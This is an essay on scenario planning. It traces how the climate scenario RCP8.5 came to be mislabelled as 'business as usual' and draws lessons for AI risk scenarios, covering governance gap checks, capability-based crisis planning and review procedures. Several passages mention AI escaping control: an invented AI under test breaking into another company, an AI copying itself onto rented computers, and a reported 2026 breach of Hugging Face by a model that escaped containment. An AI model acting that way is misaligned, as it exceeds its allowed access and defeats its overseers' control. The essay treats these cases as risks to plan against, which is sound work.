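In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that the scenarios came without probabilities. He argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that people first had to assess how likely warming was. Policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the effects might be, and would otherwise have to work out the implied ones for themselves. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try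 to guess which is likeliest to occur".

Analysts soon did what Schneider had predicted. In July 2001, climate scientists who needed probabilities for their own projections treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. That is a strong assumption, because it makes the results depend on how many high and low scenarios the scenario writers happened to produce. But the writers had a good reason not to assign probabilities, since a published percentage for the state of the world economy in 2100 would have looked far more reliable than it was.

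### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

A few years later, climate modellers wanted newer scenarios but couldn't wait for complete ones. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, modellers mainly need a low, a middle and a high path, and the reasons behind each path matter less. Researchers therefore picked four "representative concentration pathways" from the existing literature and planned to add matching social and economic assumptions later. They named each pathway after its forcing in 2100, so RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre.

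An extreme pathway is useful to modellers even if it is improbable. Every climate run mixes the effect of greenhouse gases with natural variation, and a large effect is easier to detect. Averaging over n runs reduces the natural variation only by a factor of √n, so a scenario with half the warming needs four times as many runs to show the effect as clearly. RCP8.5 also resembled the highest scenarios from earlier rounds of modelling, so modellers could compare their results with decades of earlier work.

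RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, high population growth, slow technological progress and an enormous expansion of coal use. Rapid growth in coal use seemed realistic when researchers published the scenario in 2011, because global use had risen by nearly 50% in the previous decade. The IPCC's 2013 report projected that under RCP8.5, the world would be about 4.3°C warmer in 2081–2100 than before industrialisation.

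*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) traces how the scenario came to be misleadingly labeled "business as usual". Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built it, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was near the top of the range of futures without climate policy, and more than 90% of other published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers who wanted a no-policy baseline used it, and hundreds of papers called it "business as usual". Riahi later said he wished he had been clearer.

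The pathways' developers had stated that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of them, but this evidently did little to stop people from treating RCP8.5 as business as usual. Pielke and Ritchie also blame the IPCC, which they say presented RCP8.5 as the set's only business-as-usual scenario. According to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a 2022 IPCC report said that high-end scenarios should not be presented that way.

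### The argument over plausibility

In *Emissions*, a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming by 2100, and that RCP8.5, the highest-emissions scenario, was becoming "increasingly implausible with every passing year". They wanted more realistic baselines because a policy's estimated benefits depend on what would have happened without it.

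Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 that August in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's, and argued that it was also the best match for emissions until mid-century under current and stated policies. They expected effects missing from the calculations, such as thawing permafrost, to bring the world even closer to RCP8.5, according to ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*.

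The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a recent change in trend has little effect on a running total. Suppose a scenario starts at 40 billion tonnes a year and grows by 2% annually, while real emissions match it for ten years and then stop growing. After 15 years, the real total is only about 2% below the scenario's. But if both trends continued, the scenario's yearly emissions would be more than five times the real ones by year 95. Real emissions did flatten in the 2010s, and have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

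The permafrost argument is better, but it concerns how much warming a tonne of emissions causes, not how much coal people will burn. In one set of experiments, models that simulated the carbon cycle produced 8.75 watts per square metre of forcing from RCP8.5's emissions, a fairly small increase over the scenario's nominal 8.5.

Pielke and Ritchie made the harshest criticism. They noted that RCP8.5 has coal use per person growing sixfold by 2100, when energy agencies thought coal had peaked or soon would. They insisted that climate change was real and that policies against it made sense, but they called the misuse of scenarios one of this century's most significant failures of scientific integrity so far. *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a reply in the same magazine, *Issues in Science and Technology*, called that verdict "wildly off base". The facts about coal support Pielke and Ritchie,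 but the charge about integrity is harder to sustain. Their earlier paper, *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), partly blames competing demands from different disciplines, which is a failure of coordination more than of honesty.

The probabilities that researchers eventually produced varied so widely that they might have disappointed Schneider. In one survey, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. A study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 35%. A 2024 study, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, put the chance of exceeding the 2100 emissions of RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, well below 1%. The studies asked somewhat different questions at different times, but even allowing for that, planners could have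 cited them to support very different views of the risk.

### The 2026 set

The climate models behind the IPCC's next major report will use the newest scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) point out that Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the 2020 Nature comment for this claim, which directly links the comment's criticism to the revision.

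The table compares three of the seven new scenarios with the old top scenario. Its figures come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, in which Hausfather (2026) ran all the scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| | SSP5-8.5 (old) | High | Medium | Very Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | No climate policy, heavy fossil fuel use | Governments roll back policies | 2025 policies stay frozen | Rapid cuts |
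| Net CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 126 | 55 | 34 | −6 |
| Total CO₂ 2024–2100, billion tonnes | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 | 310 |
| Warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C | 1.6°C |

The lowest scenario has also moved up, because the world didn't make the emissions cuts that the old one assumed for the 2020s. Van Vuuren and colleagues still assign no probabilities. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood is not negligible, and admit that this is a subjective judgement. They also warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely future.

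Projected warming is about 1.7°C lower under current policies than under SSP5-8.5, but Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the difference. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely baseline. A politician who claimed that climate policy had already prevented 1.7°C of warming would be repeating the mistake of treating that scenario as "business as usual."

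The argument has continued since the new scenarios were published. *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, September 2026) accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using them to bring back RCP8.5, and objected that their newspaper article called the results "forecasts". The High scenario does have about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. That is worth knowing, provided readers are also told that the scenario assumes governments abandon their policies and that 2150 is more than a century away.

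### How critics used the mistake

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025), which cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting the scenario as a likely outcome. But it criticized agencies for using the scenario to study "higher" warming, which is a reasonable and accurately labelled use. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (White House, 2025), went further and said agencies had relied on RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry. In *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, Union of Concerned Scientists analyst Barbati-Dajches (2025) called the order a smoke screen for a political agenda.

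A year later, after the new scenarios came out, Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, explain that the IPCC had neither created nor retired RCP8.5. A separate group of modellers designs the scenarios. In June, a guest writer on the contrarian blog Watts Up With That? claimed in *The Justification for Net Zero Has Vanished with the Demise of RCP8.5* (2026) that Britain's whole case for cutting emissions to net zero had gone.

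The Medium scenario still reaches 2.9°C without any of RCP8.5's assumptions about coal. Some studies that used RCP8.5 also remain useful after its retirement. For example, a study's estimate of what 3°C of warming would do to wheat harvests may be sound even if its prediction that this will happen by 2060 is not.

The scenario probably didn't cause the hostility. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation's *Project 2025*, a plan for a second Trump term, had called for removing such scenarios from environmental regulation, and the administration had other reasons to oppose climate policy. But because hundreds of papers had mislabeled the scenario, the administration's supporters could begin with an accurate criticism, which made the false claims that followed easier to believe.

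### Assuming the problem will be solved later

RCP8.5 made a future without climate policy look worse than it was likely to be. Many low-emissions scenarios, by contrast, made temperature targets look easier to meet than they were. In these scenarios, emissions fell fairly slowly and people later removed huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, usually by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. Nobody had done this at anywhere near the necessary scale.

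In a 2016 article in Science, Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, who later criticised RCP8.5, called this reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the technology failed, later generations would have to live with the warming. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in 2018 that the IPCC's pathways had helped to make removal a normal part of climate policy before much public debate about it.

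Modellers replied that they map out options and don't recommend them. If asked for a path to a strict temperature limit after decades of rising emissions, they may not find one without carbon removal. In 2018, Van Vuuren and other modellers also published alternative pathways in which changes such as eating less meat and switching faster to electricity greatly reduced the need for removal but didn't eliminate it.

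The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it leaves out that modellers usually choose to look for the cheapest path and to count future costs for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $100 in sixty years' time counts as about $5 today, so the cheapest path in a model tends to postpone the work. The scenarios therefore probably gave scientific respectability to a delay that many governments would have wanted anyway for political reasons.

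The new set of scenarios still includes carbon dioxide removal. The Very Low scenario needs 655 billion tonnes of removal by 2150. The Low-to-Negative scenario needs 2,360 billion tonnes, equal to about 60 years of emissions at today's rate, and would bury more carbon dioxide than one recent estimate of prudent storage allows. Hausfather reports these amounts beside the temperatures, which makes it much easier to see what each target depends on.

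### Studying worse outcomes

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that warming of 3°C or more was under-studied relative to its likelihood. They called for research into how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine, and for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated, and criticised the use of implausible emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that these risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

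Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers separate emissions from warming. Warming could reach 4°C without the coal use that RCP8.5 assumes, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. The Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100, and about 25% by 2150 if emissions continue. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the IAMC, the consortium of modellers behind the emissions pathways, says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new top scenario. Researchers can therefore study a 4°C world while stating how likely it is. Schneider saw no conflict between the two. Eight years after asking for probabilities, he explored a world with more than twice today's concentration of carbon dioxide in *The worst-case scenario*.

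### The central banks' shared scenarios

Central banks show how an institution can maintain a set of scenarios. Eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System in 2017, and it published its first climate scenarios in 2020. Banks use them to test how their loans and investments would fare. Some scenarios assume an orderly move away from fossil fuels, some a late and abrupt one, and some very little action and severe warming. A bank can therefore compare the losses it would face from climate policy with those from climate change.

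The network had published five versions of its scenarios by November 2024. In 2023 it dropped one scenario, in which different sectors cut emissions at very different costs, and added two others, including a fragmented world in which countries act late and unevenly. Users know when to expect changes if revisions are regular, so dropping a scenario need not look like an admission of error.

A shared set of scenarios can also spread an error to everyone who uses it. The 2024 version based its estimates of economic damage on a study in Nature, which its authors retracted in December 2025 after critics found problems with the data. The flawed data affected every bank that had used those estimates. Unlike most readers of a paper based on RCP8.5, though, the banks all knew which version they had used and who was responsible for correcting it.

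### Labelling and retiring AI scenarios

An AI scenario needs a label that states its purpose and stays with it. RCP8.5's developers put their warnings in technical papers, but the name everyone repeated contained a number that some people mistook for degrees of warming. "High" is clearer, but it doesn't indicate whether the scenario is meant for exploring, planning or persuading. The title of *AI 2027* caused similar confusion about the forecast behind it.

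The imaginary AI Risk Office could label its pandemic scenario like this:

- **Use:** testing whether safeguards stop a novice from getting help with a known virus.
- **Do not use for:** estimating the chance of a pandemic or dividing the budget.
- **Assumes:** the attacker has no laboratory training and does the practical work by hand.
- **Owner:** the head of the biology team, who reviews it every six months.
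- **Retire or rewrite if:** laboratory robots can do most of the practical work for a novice, or a large enough trial rules out a doubling of success with current models.

The last line covers changes in both directions, because a scenario can become too mild as well as too extreme. AI scenarios have to be reviewed much more often than climate scenarios, which modellers replace every six to eight years. Researchers challenged RCP8.5's coal assumptions in 2017, and modellers didn't drop that level of emissions until nine years later. By contrast, several new frontier AI models came out during a single biology trial.

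The Office should publish the scenario together with the conditions for retiring it. If climate modellers had said in 2011 that they would drop RCP8.5 once global emissions had been closer to a lower pathway for, say, ten years, they could have pointed to that rule in 2026. Trump might still have written the same post, but anyone could have checked that the modellers were following their rule.

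## Checking a set of scenarios for gaps and revising it

Rules for retiring a scenario only help with scenarios that planners have already written. To find missing ones, planners can compare their set with a longer list of dangers. Someone else should write that list, because people who overlooked a danger when choosing scenarios will probably overlook it again when checking them.

### What a thousand documents cover

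The MIT AI Risk Initiative has run this kind of check on laws, standards and other official texts. It sorted more than 1,000 documents by how well they cover 24 AI risks, the same ones Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI rules, and most are American.

The researchers used a language model to check 1,000 documents against 24 risks, which takes 24,000 judgements. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET. They later replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026). The new scale rates a document's coverage of each risk as none, minimal (a few sentences at most) or good (usually at least a paragraph of specific measures).

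*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for 684 federal documents, proposed or enacted, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The table shows some of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
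| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Interactions between many AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

None of the headline scenarios ranks first. AI pursuing its own goals, the closest category to loss of control, appears in no more documents than environmental harm, though more documents cover it well. The weapons count may be wrong because the paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the labels are wrong rather than the descriptions, the weapons count is 160.

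The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar pattern across the whole archive and warns that the model overstates coverage when a document uses the language of governance. A phrase such as "risk management" can be enough for the model to classify a document as covering governance failure, so the count of documents on that topic is probably too high. The model also mixes up neighbouring stages in the life of an AI system, such as deployment and monitoring, and often misses an industry unless the document names it.

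Six documents are also too few to show how well the model detects rare risks. If 3% of documents mention power centralization, a random sample of six would contain about 0.2 such documents on average. But even if the model had missed half of the documents that mention this risk, the true count would be 42, still lower than the counts for 15 of the other 23 risks.

### What the gap over power can prove

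The experts ranked power centralization among the five most severe risks, yet only one of the 684 documents covers it well. This is good evidence that federal documents about AI give it little coverage. It is much weaker evidence that power centralization is unregulated, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws. Competition law, election rules and limits on government surveillance all restrain the powerful without mentioning AI.

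The counts also give a major executive order the same weight as a narrow clause in a bill. Across the wider archive, only 44% of the documents classed as binding law are in force and 43% are defunct, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. A high count may therefore overstate how much protection exists against a risk.

The mismatch also doesn't prove that catastrophe scenarios crowded out concern about power. If they had, loss of control should have a high count, and it doesn't. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another explanation: no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. That could explain why the companies' frameworks contain so little about it, but governments produced these 684 documents. Officials may avoid the subject because a government could be the one gaining too much power. They may also have found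 it easier to write about privacy and security, for which they already had legal concepts.

The same check works for industries. Hung and colleagues report that the experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Ordinary banking rules probably fill some of that gap.

A planner who finds a gap should ask who else might be dealing with it. If someone can name the law and the official responsible, the planner may not need a new scenario. If nobody can, the planner should write one, even if it has no obvious test.

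### From scenarios to government functions

Even a long list of scenarios may not include the next crisis. Capability-based planning deals with this by preparing functions that are useful across many scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues have adapted it to AI crises, using four classes of threat: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power.

One way to check a set of scenarios for gaps is to choose three yes-or-no questions for each class of scenario and look for one scenario for each combination of answers, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without a person's approval. If several published scenarios fit the same combination, the most severe is used. Because the first question is about intent, a planner who always imagines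 a criminal would have to consider accidents too.

They then list 65 government functions, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions about the function:

- Does it apply, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it ready, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it?

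The rater also scores the function's effectiveness and its side effects, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Separate scores matter because a measure can stop a crisis and still do serious damage.

Here is one function, cutting off access to a deployed AI model, rated against eight invented cyber scenarios. The ratings are also invented.

| Intended? | Access | Acts alone? | Scenario | Applies | Ready | Necessary | Effect | Side effects |
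|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | Yes | A hostile state's AI attacks a power grid | Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Few | No | An insider uses a restricted model to rob a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Yes | Many | Yes | Criminals release agents built on an open model | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | Many | No | Gangs use a popular chatbot to write ransomware | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
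| No | Few | Yes | A model under test breaks into another company | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| No | Few | No | An engineer approves a faulty AI-written update | No | – | – | – | – |
| No | Many | Yes | Office agents overload a payment system | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| No | Many | No | Many firms install the same flawed AI-written code | No | – | – | – | – |

Cutting off the model would achieve little in the hostile-state scenario, because the model runs abroad. In the ransomware scenario, it would slow the gangs, but millions of innocent users would lose the chatbot. In the faulty-update scenario, it would not stop the damage, which continues after the model is gone.

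A government then picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which the function passes.

| Rule | What the function must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Apply, score at least 2 for effect and at most 2 for side effects | 3 of 8 |
| Decisive only | Score 3 for effect and at most 2 for side effects | 2 of 8 |
| Do no harm | Score at least 2 for effect and 1 for side effects | 2 of 8 |
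| No substitute | Be necessary and score at least 2 for effect | 3 of 8 |
| Worst case | Meet the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens human existence | 0 of 8 |

The function passes the no-regret rule against the insider, the model under test and the office agents, but it is ready only against the insider. For the other two, officials would need to arrange legal powers and contacts with the companies in advance. The function's result of zero under the worst-case rule is not evidence against it, since none of these eight scenarios threatens human existence.

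### What the pilot found and left out

In the real pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government could start on these before agreeing which scenario is most likely. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the state's existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. This advice is sensible and cheap to carry out, but it is generic, since knowing who is in charge would help in almost any crisis.

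When only decisive measures counted, containing deployed models moved into first place with a score of 0.32, and mobilising institutions fell to 0.04. If the library had 28 scenarios, those scores mean 9 scenarios for containment and 1 for mobilising institutions. A government that funded only the measures useful in almost every scenario might mobilise its institutions well and still have no way to stop the model.

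These results are tentative. The team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of the 65 functions, each at most twice. Across the 28 scenarios, those 13 functions account for 364 of 1,820 combinations, or a fifth of the full table. Mengesha and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative.

Even without probabilities, the choice of scenarios can skew the ranking, because each scenario counts equally. A planner who added ten more cyberattack scenarios would move cyber functions up the ranking, and the terrorism scenarios in the American planning set could have a similar effect.

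The method also favours sudden events. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins, so harm that builds up gradually is mostly missing. One of their scenarios, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable function. They suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem isn't one for emergency responders.

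When raters decide at what point a function comes into use, they assume a government acting in good faith. That is reasonable for a pandemic, but in some concentration-of-power scenarios the government may be the danger. A function such as mobilising institutions could then help that government concentrate power, and the planner would want to know which courts, legislators or foreign allies could stop it.

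### Britain's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, starts from whole societies instead of crises. It is meant for departments that want to test their policies against different futures.

| Scenario | AI's ability by about 2030 | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic growth, a market correction |
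| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Open models spread and misuse outpaces defence |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Countries struggle to verify safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Heavy job losses, profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | An arms race, AI with hidden goals in critical systems |

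The scenarios combine six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, its effect on jobs, and international cooperation. They have no assigned probabilities and assume no intervention by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes.

The officials built the original set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Voting produces a set short enough that busy officials might read it, but it also lets experts drop a scenario because it seems odd to them. Mengesha and colleagues instead try to fill every combination, which keeps the odd ones but gives them far more scenarios to rate.

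Officials published the 2023 scenarios only in April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal. For the 2026 edition, they rewrote all five scenarios and the evidence behind them, separated job losses from adoption, and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. One assumption in the new set that already needs checking is that, at the lowest capability setting, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own.

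The two methods suit different decisions. A department planning taxes or training needs the British futures, which cover unemployment, dependence on AI companions and reliance on American suppliers, while an emergency planner needs to know who can shut down a model immediately. Mengesha and colleagues made a first attempt to combine the methods and found that each of their crises could occur in at least two of the five British futures, though few fitted Slow Burn.

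### Resilience or named catastrophes?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely much less on named catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and warn that keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

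Resilience has the advantage that its benefits don't depend on a correct forecast. Working hospital backups help after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a flood. Resilience also suits harm that accumulates, since a strong press or good unemployment support can help with problems that no scenario covers.

Some dangers need measures that general preparation doesn't provide. Better backups, for example, won't shut down an AI system that has copied itself onto rented computers. That takes legal powers and contacts that a government has little other reason to arrange. Similarly, in pandemic planning, general research on a family of viruses can speed up the development of a vaccine but can't replace the vaccine.

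The pilot gives a rough idea of how large this specialised group might be. Nine of the 13 functions were useful in scenarios short of an existential disaster. The other four were useful only in existential scenarios, and all four involved containing computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure. The exact split is unreliable with so few ratings, but it seems plausible that most measures are general and only a few are specialised.

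Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that the power to cut off AI systems is itself dangerous. A government could require a court to approve each shutdown and publish the reasons afterwards. But it would still have to prepare that procedure for a particular danger, and measures to build general resilience would not include it.

### How events overtook the plans in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. By 9 June, Anthropic had launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. A planner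 who waited for the next annual review would have missed the whole period of restriction.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports that in July an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The event was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, which some planners had handled separately, with different experts for each.

The third event concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the American government about weaknesses they had found in it. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the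 findings, which they believe pose no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to their models.

Plans based on ransomware are a poor guide to this problem. Backups can restore a hospital's records but can't make them secret again, and a weakness in a shared method could affect many unrelated systems at once. Keeping the findings secret also prevents most outside experts from judging how serious they are. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing that month, wanted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

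Governments took several steps during the year. The first two in the table come from Shadow AI Watch, a website that follows AI governance.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Link to the events |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Australia's financial regulator tells banks, insurers and pension funds to improve their AI controls | The letter names Mythos |
| 1 May | Six cyber agencies from five countries issue guidance on securing AI agents | Unclear; they probably began work earlier |
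| September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing | Their statement opens with recent AI misbehaviour |
| October | Britain announces new money for AI security and biosecurity | Concern had grown after security incidents |
| 9 November | The first governments and companies sign the Paris Call | It builds on the September statement |
| Early December (reported) | The National Security Agency asks for a pause in cryptography research | Directly about the findings |

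The Australian letter and the American request have the clearest links, because each concerns a particular model or discovery. Both also came from agencies that already had responsibilities and someone to write to. Legislation was much slower, and none of the three major AI bills in Congress had become law by the start of December. That is not unusual, since Hung and colleagues found that one earlier measure mentioning AI took 664 days from proposal to enactment.

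### Did other scenarios lose attention?

The evidence so far is mixed. The cyber incidents did not displace pandemics as a concern in Britain, where biology received the largest share of the October funding and the same package included work on jobs. The Paris Call left out jobs, inequality and the environment, which the New Delhi declaration had covered. The Call's different host and smaller group of signatories may partly explain these omissions.

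News coverage can also draw attention to other risks. Axios mentioned the Hugging Face breach in an article about the experts' ranking, so readers who may have come for the hacking story could also learn about concentration of power and false information. One article can't show how coverage changed overall.

The document mapping is a better test because it provides a baseline. The federal count stops on 20 January 2026 and the MIT AI Risk Initiative took its snapshot of the wider archive on 23 March, both before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Researchers could sort the documents from April onwards with the same model and instructions, then compare the two periods.

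Anyone checking for crowding out would need to report both the number and the share of documents that mention a topic. Suppose 20 of 200 documents mentioned inequality before April and 20 of 300 afterwards, because officials had written 100 more about hacking. The share would fall from 10% to about 7%, even though the number mentioning inequality had not changed. A fall in that number would be better evidence of crowding out, and records of staff moving from one team to another would be better still.

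### A procedure for reviewing the set

The imaginary AI Risk Office could use the following procedure. The numbers are suggestions, and a larger agency might choose others.

One named official should be responsible for the whole set, and a panel of about nine people should review it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. A panel of only developers and officials would therefore leave out the people most likely to be harmed. The Office should appoint technical experts along with, for example, a hospital manager and someone who handles fraud complaints. At least one member needs clearance to read secret findings and should tell the others whether those findings would change a scenario, even if the reasons must stay secret.

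The panel should check the signposts every three months and review the whole set of scenarios once a year. At the annual review, it compares the scenarios with an outside list of risks, then looks for missing attackers, victims and industries. For each gap, it either records who is dealing with it or commissions a new scenario.

A signpost is an observable event that planners agree in advance will require them to revise their scenarios. If one occurs, the panel should meet within 30 days.

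| Signpost | Required change |
|---|---|
| A developer withholds a model because of a dangerous ability | Rewrite the threat models that involve that ability |
| An AI system escapes containment and breaks into an outside network | Revise the cyber and loss-of-control scenarios together |
| A new weakness affects many unrelated systems at once | Add a scenario in which restoring backups is not enough |
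| Recorded losses from AI-enabled fraud exceed 1 billion in a year | Give fraud its own scenario and budget line |
| A large enough trial rules out a doubling of novices' success | Rewrite or retire the pandemic scenario |

The first two signposts would have triggered reviews in April and July 2026, and the cryptography findings might have met the third. The fraud signpost uses a yearly total because no single fraud would alert the panel. The last signpost is meant to prompt revisions that make the set less alarming, since the others would only ever make it more so.

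Before retiring a scenario, the official should list every test, rule and budget line that depends on it. Some will still be useful for other scenarios, but others may no longer be justified, as could happen to the four containment functions if a government dropped its existential scenarios. The panel should decide what happens to each one before the retirement takes effect. The Office then publishes the date, the reason and any replacement, and keeps the old version available, so that people don't mistake a planned revision for a cover-up, as some did with RCP8.5.

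Every panel member should declare their employer, investments, grants and public predictions about AI, and the Office should publish the declarations. Predictions are included because someone who has forecast a catastrophe for years may find it hard to vote to retire that scenario. A member whose employer or team would gain money from a scenario can give evidence about it but should not vote on it. AI companies know things nobody else does, so excluding them altogether would make the scenarios worse.

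The Office's own staff have interests too. The biology team would lose money if the panel retired the pandemic scenario, so the team's head, who looks after that scenario day to day, should not decide whether to keep it.

The panel should apply the same rule to the studies it uses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey of experts and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results. Anthropic, which some of the government documents are meant to regulate, makes Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that sorted them. Nothing suggests that this affected the counts, but the Office could repeat the sorting with another company's model and have people check the documents that the two models sort differently.
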